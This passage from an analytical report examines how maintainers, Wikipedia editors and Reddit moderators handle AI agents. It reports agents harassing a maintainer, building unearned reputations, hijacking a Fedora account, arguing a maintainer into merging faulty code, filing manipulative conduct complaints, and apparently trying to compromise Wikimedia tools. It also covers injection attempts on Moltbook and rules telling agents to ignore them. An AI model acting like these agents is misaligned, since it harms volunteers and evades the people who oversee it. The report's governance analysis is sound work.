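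Later events gave evidence both for and against the operator having directed the attack. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if its operator wanted to cause trouble. But the operator stayed silent for six days and never gave a name. Somebody also created a cryptocurrency named after the agent within two hours of the story spreading on Hacker News, a forum for programmers. That would give a motive for a stunt, though Shambaugh suspects unconnected opportunists. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might well make such an attack unprompted, but pointed out that an operator could just as easily prompt it and stay in full control.

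The missing evidence is the record of messages between the operator and the agent. A copy from the operator would help, and a model provider's log would show whether anyone had altered it. The log search that Chocron and colleagues propose might have worked here, because Shambaugh's refusal was distinctive text that the agent must have read within a known period. Someone with the authority to request the search would have had to approach several companies, and the search would have failed if the agent was using an open model on the operator's machine when it read the refusal.

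Shambaugh thinks it matters less than people assume whether an operator ordered the attack, because harassment that is easy to order is as worrying as harassment that nobody ordered. That seems right from the victim's position, but the distinction matters more for the remedy. A penalty might deter an operator who would order an attack, while a careless operator needs a reason to check what the agent is about to publish.

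### How an agent can acquire a good record

Maintainers often judge a stranger by their past contributions. An account named Kai Gritun, reportedly created on 1 February 2026, proposed more than 100 changes to 95 projects. It attracted attention only after it emailed a maintainer.

The account averaged barely more than one proposal per project, so it would have looked like an ordinary newcomer to each maintainer. GitHub could see the whole pattern, as could anyone who looked through the account's history. If maintainers accepted a fifth of the proposals, the account would have about 20 merged contributions. A person who spent a weekend on each would need nearly five months to make that many.

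A contribution record used to be evidence that someone had put in time. If software can build another one in weeks, the account is closer to a disposable identity, even if every contribution is genuine and good.

People were collecting unearned reputation before agents could do it well. Socket, a software security company, described accounts that made useless contributions to look established. A maintainer who looks closely can dismiss these, but working code from an agent hides the motive better. Someone with a trusted account may then find it easier to slip in something harmful. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a growing number of attackers plant malicious code in popular projects. An early record of helpful fixes would look the same whether the operator meant to help or was preparing an attack.

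An agent can also exploit a track record that someone else earned. In May 2026, Adam Williamson, who works on quality assurance for the Linux-based operating system Fedora, found that an unsupervised agent appeared to be operating a contributor's account. It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc* reports that the agent closed bugs, posted invented fixes and got bad code into Fedora's installer. Williamson wrote that the agent had answered a maintainer's objections with one generated justification after another until the maintainer gave in and merged a faulty fix.

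The account's owner replied that someone had stolen his credentials and that the agent wasn't his. Williamson passed this on and asked other contributors to help review everything the account had done. If the owner is right, investigators who went by the account's name found a victim. His colleagues could repair the damage without knowing whether the agent was his, but they had to check the account's history by hand.

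### How maintainers have responded

Many projects were already struggling with the volume of submissions. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) that a popular project used to receive two or three bug reports a week and some now receive hundreds at once. Many submitters can't answer follow-up questions. A rule like matplotlib's, which requires a human who understands the change, at least gives the maintainer someone who can answer those questions.

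Other projects have gone further, and Danjou's *GitHub Is Thinking About Killing Pull Requests* describes several of their measures. The drawing tool tldraw stopped accepting any code from outsiders. Its creator, Steve Ruiz, asked why he would want someone else to write code if writing it was the easy part.

The project behind the data-transfer tool curl ended its bug bounty, which had paid more than $100,000 over seven years to people who found security flaws. Fewer than 5% of reports were valid, so maintainers had to read over 20, on average, to find one real flaw. Even at that rate, sending reports could be worthwhile for someone who could generate them at almost no cost. Ending the bounty reduces the incentive to send bad reports, but it also reduces the reward for careful researchers.

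The maintainers of Ghostty, a program for typing commands to a computer, permanently ban people who submit bad AI-generated code and put their names on a public list that other projects can use. The list makes a ban more serious for someone who uses the same name everywhere. It would have had little effect on MJ Rathbun's operator, who had given the agent its own accounts.

Under a vouching system, a project admits only newcomers recommended by someone it already trusts. If the project also holds people responsible for those they recommend, they have something to lose by vouching for a stranger's agent. Vouching is weak against a stolen account like the one in Fedora, because the account would still have its recommendations.

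### GitHub's controls on contributions

In February 2026, GitHub added options to turn pull requests off or accept them only from collaborators, meaning people with permission to change the code (GitHub, *New repository settings for configuring pull request access*, 2026). In June, it added a cap on how many pull requests each outsider can have open at once (GitHub, *Limit open pull requests for users without write access*, 2026). Maintainers can exempt people they trust, which is a simple form of vouching. In August, GitHub let organisations apply one cap to all their projects (GitHub, *Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026).

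Another setting restricts who can open issues, which people use to report bugs or request features. Visual Studio Magazine's *New GitHub Switch Limits Repo Issue Creation to Collaborators Only* (2026) describes it as a response to the same pressure.

These settings would have done little about MJ Rathbun or Kai Gritun unless projects were willing to shut out other strangers as well:

| Control | Effect on MJ Rathbun's request to matplotlib | Effect on Kai Gritun's proposals to 95 projects |
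|---|---|---|
| Pull requests from collaborators only | Would have blocked it, along with every newcomer's | Would have blocked them in projects that used the setting |
| Cap on open pull requests | None, because one request is enough to start a dispute | Almost none, because most projects received only one |
| Issues from collaborators only | None | None |

GitHub acknowledges the gap in the middle row. Ashley Wolf, its director of open-source programmes, writes in *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* that a cap for each project does nothing about someone who contributes to hundreds of projects at once. In June the company was exploring controls that would work across projects. It also planned to let contributors bypass a cap automatically if they had an earlier merged contribution, an old enough account or membership of an organisation. An agent like Kai Gritun could meet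 the first condition quickly and the second by waiting.

The cap helps make users responsible for their AI agents' requests, because requests that an agent opens for a user count towards that user's limit. A person therefore can't avoid the limit by handing the work to an agent under the same account. The cap doesn't have this effect when the agent has its own account.

Other controls apply to agents that a project chooses to use. Digital Magazin's *GitHub Governance für Agenten in Issues* (2026) describes a preview released in July in which an agent gives a reason for each action on an issue and rates its own confidence as high, medium or low. The system applies high-confidence actions automatically and holds the rest for a person. It would therefore apply a mistaken action without review if the agent was confident, as the tour company's agent might have been about the eleven museums.

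By November, GitHub had also made its Agentic Workflows generally available. These run coding agents with read-only permission by default and write changes in separate steps. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) cautions that the protections don't cover workflows that a project gives direct write permission. A maintainer who uses these tools knows who is responsible for the agent and can switch it off, but may not know who runs an agent from outside the project or how to reach that person.

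### Newcomers and useful contributions

Accepting code only from collaborators keeps agents out, but it also harms human beginners and the project. Shambaugh wrote up the speed improvement for a beginner, and a project with this rule can't accept that beginner's first attempt. New contributors can become reviewers, much as each new farmer on Ostrom's canal also watched the water. The rule may save maintainers time this year but leave nobody who has learned enough to replace them.

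A cap is gentler, because it lets everyone contribute but makes them choose what to send. GitHub quotes a maintainer of Homebrew, a tool for installing software, who says the cap keeps outside contributions at a level his project can handle. Another testimonial comes from OpenClaw, the project whose software ran MJ Rathbun. OpenClaw had been building bots to fight spam in its own queue. GitHub chose these testimonials, so they aren't evidence of how many newcomers gave up.

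How much a project loses by turning agents away depends on the quality of their contributions, for which the evidence is weak. Danjou cites an estimate by Xavier Portilla Edo, who works on AI development tools, that one in ten AI-generated pull requests is legitimate. Danjou also cites a study of 470 pull requests by CodeRabbit, a vendor, which found 1.7 times as many problems in AI-authored code. Neither figure measures how often maintainers accept contributions from agents that act alone, rather than from people who use AI and check the result.

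GitHub's totals suggest that projects are still accepting plenty of code. Merged pull requests rose from about 25 million a month in January 2023 to more than 90 million a month by June 2026. But the totals don't separate agents from people, or outside contributors from colleagues. Zorz, summarising a six-author paper for the Association for Computing Machinery, reports that figures on AI's effects across open source are hard to collect because each project governs itself.

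Agents can produce useful work. Google says its CodeMender agent contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects between April and October 2025. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a later pilot by GitHub and Microsoft in which thousands of raw AI findings led to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, that is at most about one report for every 20 findings. That ratio is close to the share of valid reports that led curl to end its bounty, though duplicates may account for some of the reduction.

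GitHub and Microsoft did the sorting before the maintainers saw anything. Companies with staff and a reputation among developers have the means and a reason to do this. An anonymous operator who tells an agent not to ask questions leaves the sorting to whoever reviews the pull request.

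## Wikipedia's editors and the Wikimedia Foundation

Wikipedia works much like the travel guide in the museum example but is far larger, with more than 67 million articles in over 300 languages. Almost anyone can edit it. Volunteers in each language edition write its articles and set its editorial rules. The Wikimedia Foundation, a nonprofit funded by donations, runs the servers and employs security staff. Volunteers can see what an account writes, while the Foundation can also see traffic that never changes a page. In 2026, volunteers on the English edition caught agents that were writing articles, and the Foundation found others that were mostly downloading data.

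### How volunteers check edits

Every Wikipedia page has a public history that lists each change and the account that made it. A Foundation spokesperson quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026) says this openness helps volunteers keep the encyclopedia reliable. Anyone can look through an agent's edits, and any editor can restore the earlier text. But a bad edit to an obscure article may go unnoticed for a long time.

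New articles get closer attention. Volunteer patrollers review each one, according to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, a newsletter article about one of the agents. Patrollers can have an obviously AI-generated draft deleted without the usual review period.

Wikipedia also requires people to get approval before they run a bot, an account that edits automatically. One approved bot's page names its operator, Taavi, links to the requests for approval, and says the source code is public. It includes a request for administrators, the volunteers who can block accounts, to block the bot if it malfunctions or causes harm, and explains how to do so without stopping other bots on the same service.

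Approval ties a bot to a lasting identity, so Taavi has a reputation to lose if the bot does damage. An operator who never applies for approval avoids that risk until someone notices the bot.

### Looking for AI-written text

In 2023, volunteers started WikiProject AI Cleanup to find and remove AI-generated material that breaks Wikipedia's rules. IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* retells an interview with Ellia Lebleu, one of the founders. She and other editors had noticed several articles with the same odd style. 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes* adds that they reproduced similar styles with ChatGPT, which helped them identify common catchphrases.

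The early signs of AI writing were easy to spot. Articles repeated phrases such as "rich cultural heritage" or had headings such as "Why is this important?" Some contained text a chatbot had addressed to its user, including refusals that began "as an AI language model", The Decoder reports. By 2025, Lebleu says, the signs were more structural, such as grouping things in threes and denying one claim to assert another. Editors also consider behaviour, and have reason to suspect AI when an account creates five articles of several thousand words each within five minutes.

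Invented references have become much rarer because models can now find real sources. Lebleu says citations that don't support the text are still extremely common. They are harder to catch than a made-up book because the patroller has to read the source.

None of the stylistic signs is conclusive. Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing says they also appear in people's writing, because language models learned from human text, including Wikipedia. Research cited in Wikipedia's *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide* found that heavy users of language models can tell whether an article is AI-generated about 90% of the time.

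That might suggest that one accusation in ten is wrong, but the true proportion depends on how many of the articles are AI-written. Suppose that a reviewer judges 1,000 articles and is right about 90% of the AI-written ones and 90% of the human-written ones:

| AI-written articles among the 1,000 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 95 | 68% |
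| 200 | 180 | 80 | 31% |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 10% |

A reviewer who judged every new article by its style would therefore accuse many innocent people. The risk is lower if she only examines articles that already look suspicious for another reason, since a larger share of those will be AI-written. Most of the submissions that editors identify as AI-generated come from newcomers, so honest newcomers probably face the most suspicion.

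Lebleu has also worked with Pangram, which makes AI-detection software, to estimate how much new material is machine-written. Pangram flagged about 20% of new articles and drafts as AI-generated in late 2025 and 15% or 16% in early 2026. Lebleu calls these figures a very conservative lower bound. The software produced no false positives on Wikipedia text from before ChatGPT, which suggests that it rarely flags human writing, but this test doesn't measure how much AI text it misses. An earlier Princeton study, described in *Artificial intelligence in Wikimedia projects*, put the share at about 5% of 3,000 articles created in August 2024. That sample didn't include drafts, so the two estimates aren't directly comparable.

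Lebleu offers two explanations for the recent fall. New rules may have discouraged people from submitting AI-written articles, or models may be improving faster than the tools that detect them. The second explanation doesn't require a large change. If the true share had stayed at 20% but Pangram missed between a fifth and a quarter of the AI-written articles, it would report 15% or 16%.

The first explanation probably depends on an earlier rule, because English Wikipedia adopted its current one only on 20 March 2026. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, a review of 2025, mentions a guideline against using language models to generate new articles. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could generate test articles with the models available in each period and measure what share Pangram detects. If the share were the same for both periods, the rules would be the more likely cause.

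### TomWikiAssist

In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing articles about AI safety and long-term forecasting. It also created several new ones. The Wikipedian describes one of them, "Long Bets", as a competent summary that could pass a casual review but not an expert's.

Patrollers recognised the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March. ForkLog credits a volunteer called SecretSpectre with noticing the account first. When questioned, the account replied that it was an agent built with Claude and OpenClaw, the software that MJ Rathbun also used. It posted a notice on its user page that an AI agent operated the account and took responsibility for verifying everything it added. The disclosure was useful, but the promise meant little because editors had no way to enforce it.

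Lebleu, who edits as Chaotic Enby, blocked the account for running as an unapproved bot. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) reports that the agent admitted it hadn't applied for approval. Editors also posted text intended to make the underlying model refuse to continue, which seemed to work the first time but not the second.

A blocked account can usually still edit its own discussion page. Less than a week later, the editor who had blocked the agent used that page to ask what it had been trying to do. The agent replied at length and named the person who supposedly operated it.

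After further exchanges, the agent posted a complaint about the editors' conduct. It accused one editor of harassment, and of incivility for calling it a "clanker", an insulting word for a robot. It also claimed that asking who operated it was an attack on a private person. The block prevented the agent from using the noticeboard for such complaints, so it asked an uninvolved editor to file one for it. It then lost access to its discussion page as well.

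Wikipedia's conduct rules let volunteers defend themselves against people who treat them badly. A farmer in Valencia had to go to the water court to complain, which presumably discouraged trivial cases. An agent needs only seconds to write a complaint that cites three policies. Editors then have to read it, and they can't ignore every complaint from a suspected agent, because some suspects will be people.

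The agent continued its protest on its blog and on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. In a blog post, it called the block fair but portrayed the editors who had questioned it as hostile, and left out the complaint.

This resembles MJ Rathbun's reaction to matplotlib's refusal, but here the operator has given his name and a partial explanation. According to Gizmodo, Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial software company Covexent, told 404 Media that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about its experience, so the blog posts are not reliable evidence of what an agent does unprompted.

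Jacobs thought that Wikipedia lacked some important material and that the agent could do a decent job of adding it. Digitalis reports that he set up an email address so the agent could register, then let it work out the rest. By the agent's account, it chose the articles itself and published without human approval. Jacobs called the ban an overreaction. In an interview listed in Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026), he said he was surprised by how upset some people became.

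Editors had learned the operator's name without a technical investigation, but they couldn't easily use it. Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing another user's real identity, a rule that protects volunteers from harassment. The Wikipedian asks whether any human is responsible when an agent reveals a name, and whether it matters if the name is correct. The agent might have invented the name, and anyone who repeated it would then have exposed an uninvolved person. If Jacobs had applied for bot approval, editors would have had a username to contact and wouldn't have needed his real name.

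### HermeneuticMind and editing at human pace

On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind. The account was making AI-generated edits to a range of articles through household internet connections. It ignored warnings and never announced that it was an agent. It then stopped editing, and Wikipedia blocked it without a dispute like the one over TomWikiAssist.

Editors could block both accounts, but they learned much less from HermeneuticMind. They could ask TomWikiAssist about its purpose, and they knew which model and software it used. For HermeneuticMind, they had only its edits and technical traces, which are little help if the same operator returns under a new name.

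The comparison also shows a problem with relying on disclosure, because an operator who only wants an account to last would conclude that silence is safer. TomWikiAssist, which disclosed what it was, and HermeneuticMind, which did not, both lost their accounts, but editors had to work out what was happening before HermeneuticMind lost its. According to ForkLog, one editor told 404 Media that they had been very fortunate that TomWikiAssist operated openly.

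Editors had been discussing such agents since mid-February, in a thread that had more than 140 comments when The Wikipedian described it. Some thought Wikipedia's existing rule against "bot-like editing" was enough, whatever technology an account used. Others replied that older bots had caused concern because they made many edits quickly, whereas an agent can edit at a human volunteer's pace.

Fast editing is a sensible warning sign for a conventional bot. It typically makes the same small change to many pages, so an error in its code can damage thousands of them before anyone intervenes. An agent that writes prose can do harm more slowly, by making a different mistake in each article.

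Suppose an agent adds a sourced paragraph every 20 minutes for eight hours a day. It would make 24 edits, which a keen volunteer might also manage, and a limit of ten edits a minute would never affect it. A patroller who needs 15 minutes to check each paragraph against its source would need six hours to check one day's work. An operator with five such accounts would create 30 hours of checking a day, though no account would look unusually busy.

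An agent that runs through the night is easier to notice. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports Lebleu's warning that an agent can run 24 hours a day and cause far more disruption than a human editor, even one with AI assistance. Running all day, the agent in the example would make 72 edits. Editors could detect the lack of breaks from its public history, as Shambaugh did with MJ Rathbun, but this wouldn't help with an agent that runs for only part of the day.

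Some editors wondered whether TomWikiAssist was really an agent. Another replied that it made no practical difference, because editors would treat a person pretending to be an agent the same way. That is right for the immediate response, but the difference matters for estimating how much worse the problem could get, because a person would still have to do the work themselves.

### The rule of 20 March 2026

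English Wikipedia's earlier guideline prohibited only using AI to generate new articles from scratch. The rule editors adopted on 20 March also prohibits using language models to generate or rewrite content in existing articles. The rule has two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest basic copyedits to their own writing and accept some of them after checking, as long as the model adds no content of its own. They may also use a model to help translate articles from other language editions, subject to separate guidance.

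Maiberg reports in *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* that the vote was 40 to 2. Lebleu wrote the proposal with help from WikiProject AI Cleanup. *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints* (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026) recounts that editors had previously been too divided to agree on a broad rule, but that Lebleu told 404 Media the remaining "cautious optimism" was turning to "genuine worry". The first motive was practical, since editors were receiving large volumes of AI-generated text and lacked suitable tools to deal with it.

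The rule saves editors work because they no longer have to find an error in an AI-written paragraph before removing it. They still have to decide whether AI wrote the paragraph, which they can't always know for certain. The rule also prohibits accurate text from cautious people who use AI well, because of how they produced it. David Lovett, an editor who writes a newsletter about Wikipedia, told Adair that the rule wasn't strict enough.

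An agent can break the March rule, the requirement for bot approval, or both. The March rule covers article text, whether a person or an agent submits it, while the approval requirement covers automation, even by a bot that only corrects punctuation. TomWikiAssist was blocked for lacking approval, two weeks before the March rule. Editors would still need the approval requirement for an agent that changed a tool's settings without writing any prose.

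According to CoinGeek, Wikipedia's guidelines allow editors to strike out or hide comments that are obviously AI-generated, and repeated misuse may lead to a block or ban. This resembles Ostrom's graduated sanctions and may work well for newcomers who didn't know the rule, which now appears in welcome messages and editing help. But warnings won't change an agent's behaviour if its operator never reads them and the agent can't act on them itself.

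Some models may follow the rule without a penalty. Lebleu says that Claude has sometimes declined to write a Wikipedia article because it would violate the site's policies. Editors can't count on such refusals, since TomWikiAssist used Claude and still wrote for Wikipedia, although under the earlier guideline. Lebleu expects refusals to deter people who know little about the technology, but notes that others can switch to open models and modify them.

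Volunteers and the Foundation are also building tools to reduce the work of checking. The Foundation's Paste Check should flag text pasted directly from certain chatbots. An editor has built another tool that uses AI to check whether a source supports the claim attached to it. Lebleu concedes that the tool will sometimes be wrong. It could still save patrollers time if they use it to choose which citations to read first.

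### The Foundation's search for OpenAI's agents

Volunteers found TomWikiAssist by reading its articles. Reading articles would not have revealed most of the activity that the Wikimedia Foundation described on 5 October 2026. The Foundation had investigated its own sites after several organisations disclosed break-ins or attempted break-ins by AI agents. OpenAI's agents had already turned up on other public wikis, and Fortune (2026) covered their discovery on a German one.

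The Foundation found edits that it believes came from agents operated by OpenAI. Almost all were tests in sandboxes, practice areas that general readers don't normally see. A few changed the settings of a citation tool. The Foundation considers these edits potentially malicious and thinks the agents meant to use the tool to fetch data from other services. Nobody had sought bot approval for any of the edits.

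Agents also tried and failed to compromise Etherpad, a public note-taking tool that the Foundation hosts. Other agents used it to take notes about their tasks. The Foundation found no evidence that agents had coordinated through its systems or compromised any systems or data.

Downloading was the largest part of the activity. The agents made millions of requests and crawled millions of pages, mainly on Wikidata, a database of facts, and Wikimedia Commons, a collection of images and other media. They also sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, which lets researchers and developers search the database.

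The Foundation says this traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of the query service in May. Half of outside queries timed out during the incident, and six servers supplied data more than 20 hours old, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026), which cites the Foundation's incident report.

The total number of queries isn't enough to determine whether OpenAI's agents caused the outage. A total of 300,000 queries would average about one every nine seconds if spread over a month, but 83 a second if sent within an hour. Some queries also take far more computing than others. To judge the agents' contribution, the Foundation would need to compare the timing and computing load of their queries with those of everyone else's during the outage.

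Mint's *OpenAI bots made millions of Wikipedia requests, may have contributed to outage* reports that OpenAI's internal review had not verified that its agents were responsible for the outage. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, thanked the Foundation for its detailed findings and said the company was working with it to analyse the activity.

The Foundation complained that the activity was difficult and laborious to investigate and attribute. It words its attribution cautiously, referring repeatedly to agents that it "believes" OpenAI operated. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, links to a file of the edits that the Foundation has published, so outsiders can examine them. Outsiders can't examine the millions of page requests, which leave no public history. The Foundation also concentrated on OpenAI, so its findings don't show how much similar traffic came from other companies' agents.

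Almost five months passed between the outage and the Foundation's public statement. Presumably OpenAI could have investigated its side faster if someone had asked, because it was the operator as well as the model provider and should have had the records for both roles. But in May the Foundation had no reliable sign that OpenAI was the company to contact.

The Foundation therefore wants AI companies, at a minimum, to make their agents easy for nonprofit websites to identify, so the sites can choose how to deal with them. Even a basic verified label would have let staff slow down one company's traffic during an outage without blocking everyone who used similar software. A label wouldn't stop a company from sending too many requests.

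The Foundation also argues that companies must help avoid and repair the damage. It reported in 2025 that bots had increased its bandwidth use by 50% since 2024 and accounted for 65% of its most resource-consuming traffic. Several technology companies have partnerships that give them more efficient access to the Foundation's data, but OpenAI does not, according to Engadget's *Wikimedia links OpenAI agents to an outage and unauthorized activity*.

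AI companies have a stake in Wikipedia because they train their models on it. Lebleu says some of them value it because people wrote it. But a company that paid for servers or restrained its agents would help its competitors too, so each has the same reason as the travel guide's volunteers to leave the expense and work to somebody else. At present, much of that falls on the Foundation's donors and on volunteers who check the edits.

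## Moderators and researchers on Reddit and Moltbook

Unlike Wikipedia editors, who can check a paragraph's source, forum moderators usually have no way to check what strangers say about their own lives. In 2025, volunteer moderators on the discussion site Reddit learned that researchers had been posting AI-written personal stories in their forum for months. In early 2026, people watching Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, could not tell which posts came from humans.

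### The Zurich experiment

The Reddit forum r/changemyview has about 3.8 million subscribers. Members post opinions they accept may be flawed, and others try to change their minds. The forum prohibits undisclosed AI-generated comments. Researchers from the University of Zurich broke that rule in an experiment to find out how persuasive language models could be. The experiment ran for about four months and overlapped with the 2024 US election campaign.

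The researchers tried to launch 34 accounts, according to *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025). Reddit shadow-banned 21 of them within two weeks, so they could still view the forum but nobody else there could see their posts. The other 13 posted about 1,700 comments. The moderators name those 13 accounts and describe some of the characters they played in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), the statement that disclosed the experiment to members. One claimed to be a rape victim and another a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers also had a second model guess members' age, ethnicity, politics and other attributes from their past posts, so the comments could appeal to them personally.

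The researchers say they reviewed every comment by hand. The accounts therefore had more human direction than most AI agents, though readers of the forum couldn't have known that.

The accounts posted about 1,700 comments in four months, which is 14 a day, or roughly one per account each day. The researchers put the forum's traffic at 7,000 posts a day, so a moderator would have had to read about 500 to come across one of theirs. The moderators did not know about the experiment while it was running. One of them, Logan MacGregor, told the podcast Community Signal that he had recognised one of the accounts as a bot before he joined the team. He suspected a foreign government's disinformation campaign, although the comments didn't really fit that explanation, and he never reported the account. He doubts the team could have dealt with the accounts anyway, because reports were piling up, which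 was why it had recruited him.

The moderators first learned of the experiment around 17 March 2025, when the researchers wrote to them as a planned step in the study. The researchers supplied a draft of the results and a list of the accounts, and answered questions quickly. Attribution was easy because the operators wanted to publish their work, whereas someone using the same accounts for a scam would have had no reason to contact the moderators.

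### How Reddit and the university responded

Reddit banned all the accounts. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was preparing formal legal demands. Deccan Herald reports that he also said Reddit had detected many of the accounts, which is fair, since it had removed 21 of the 34 (62%). But 404 Media reports that Reddit didn't know about the experiment until it was over, so the company had apparently removed those 21 without realising that they belonged to one project. The experiment continued with the other 13.

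The university's ethics committee had reviewed the project in advance. It advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The moderators also say that the researchers later switched from arguments based on people's values, which the committee had considered, to personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

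After the moderators complained, the university formally warned the principal investigator but declined to oppose publication, saying that the risks were minimal and the insights important. Sara Gilbert, who directs a Cornell University laboratory that studies online communities, was more concerned. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), she asked whether members would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't.

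The moderators wanted the study to stay unpublished because a publication was what the researchers stood to gain by breaking the rules. Account bans had not stopped the researchers, but public criticism did, since they had academic careers to protect. They apologised, decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

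The ethics committee also promised to coordinate with online communities before future experiments. The moderators point out that researchers can study persuasion without deceiving anyone. OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the same forum, without posting there.

### Who was posting on Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a forum where agents post and vote while people watch. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw. TomWikiAssist, the agent that Wikipedia's editors had blocked, used the forum to complain about them. Posts about machine consciousness and an invented religion called Crustafarianism soon drew worldwide attention as possible signs of what agents do when left to themselves.

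The security company Wiz found that Moltbook's database was open to anyone. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the 1.5 million registered agents belonged to only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 each. The site did not check whether an "agent" was an AI system or a person using a script, and it did not limit how many agents an owner could register. Wiz reported the open database on 31 January, and Moltbook secured it within about three hours.

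The ownership figures show that the number of agents was a poor guide to the number of independent participants. They don't show who wrote the posts. Whether a person has one agent or 88, they may dictate every post or let the agents write their own.

The open database also makes the site's first days harder to study. It exposed the credentials that agents used to prove their identity, and Wiz confirmed that an outsider could edit existing posts. An early post might therefore come from someone other than the named agent or its owner.

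### What posting times can show

In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li of Tsinghua University tried to separate human influence from autonomous behaviour by looking at when agents posted. Li collected 226,938 posts by 55,932 agents from Moltbook's first two weeks. OpenClaw agents wake at set intervals, at least four hours apart under Moltbook's instructions, and then choose whether to post. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would keep a fairly regular rhythm, which an owner would disturb by telling it to post.

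Li measures how regularly an agent posts by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a score of about 0.2. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but give about 1.3. Li treats a score below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and a score above 1 as a sign of human influence.

| Timing of posts | Agents | Share of agents with at least five posts | Share of all agents in the data |
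|---|---|---|---|
| Regular (below 0.5) | 1,510 | 15.3% | 2.7% |
| In between | 2,941 | 29.9% | 5.3% |
| Irregular (above 1) | 5,387 | 54.8% | 9.6% |
| Too few posts to classify | 46,094 | – | 82.4% |

The 54.8% is a share of agents rather than posts, and it leaves out the great majority of agents, which posted fewer than five times. It therefore doesn't measure how much of Moltbook's activity came from people posing as agents. Irregular timing also doesn't show that a person wrote anything, since an agent on a laptop that its owner closes at night might post at gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours.

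The method can also miss agents that nobody is directing. An agent that wakes exactly on schedule but posts on a random half of its visits will score about 0.7 in the long run, which puts it in the middle group. It would have to post on more than three-quarters of its visits to count as regular. The median member of the regular group posted 11.3 times a day, although waking every four hours allows only six visits a day. Some of these accounts may have been running simple scripts, which run at precise intervals.

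Li's main check on the method uses a shutdown that followed the security breach. Owners had to reconnect their agents by hand afterward. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that accounts run by people came back first. But elsewhere in the paper, Li writes that the regular agents resumed before the human operators did, and counts this as support too. Li also says the shutdown lasted 44 hours, but the stated start and end are 68 hours apart. Li finished the study in under three weeks with a lot of help from AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

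Li also found that none of six viral themes began with a clearly regular account, but could classify the timing of only four of the six originators. If 15.3% of accounts are regular, four picked at random would all fall outside that group about half the time, so the finding is weaker evidence than it sounds. One of the two themes whose originators Li couldn't classify, agents writing about "my human", echoed the site's instructions, which suggested sharing something "you helped your human with today".

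To measure how often the method is wrong, researchers would need posts with known authors. They could run their own agents on such a site, prompt some of them by hand and leave the rest alone. Even then, timing wouldn't reveal whether an owner had told an agent in advance what to post about.

The timing evidence is more convincing when it links accounts. Four accounts produced 32% of the comments that Li collected up to 5 February, nearly all on that day. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Four independent agents are unlikely to do that hundreds of times. Li suspects a single operator but notes that the comments varied more than usual, which could mean several operators or a deliberate mix of prompts. A site can limit the accounts without knowing which explanation is right. After Moltbook intervened, their share fell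 to 0.5%.

### Agents that warn other agents

On a forum of agents, informal monitoring would have to come largely from the agents themselves. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, looked for signs of it in 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments by 14,490 agents. They counted a post as an instruction if it contained words such as "run", "must" or "how to", which 18.4% did. They also classified replies by keyword, counting those with phrases such as "unsafe" or "don't do this" as warnings. Most replies were neutral, and endorsements outnumbered warnings, but warnings made up a larger share of replies to instructions than of those to other posts.

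Keywords are a crude way to recognise a warning. If an agent advises others to keep their passwords private, the reply "Yes, sharing them is unsafe" would count as a warning against that advice, even though it agrees. Manik and Wang call the difference significant but don't report a statistical test. They also assume that agents wrote every post and comment, which Wiz's findings make doubtful. They could not see whether any agent followed an instruction, or abandoned one after a warning.

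A warned agent may never respond. Li cites a study by Lin and colleagues in which more than 93% of comments on Moltbook received no reply. In Li's own data, when one agent commented on another's post, the second reciprocated only about 1% of the time, compared with 20% to 30% in typical human social networks.

An operator may even tell an agent to ignore criticism. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) includes sample rules for a cautious Moltbook agent, which must disengage if another agent challenges it and must not follow instructions in other agents' posts. The rules are sensible, because some posts try to hijack the agents that read them. Li cites a Simula Research Laboratory report of such attempts in 2.6% of the site's content. But an agent with these rules would probably also disregard a sincere warning, because that too is an instruction from a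 stranger.

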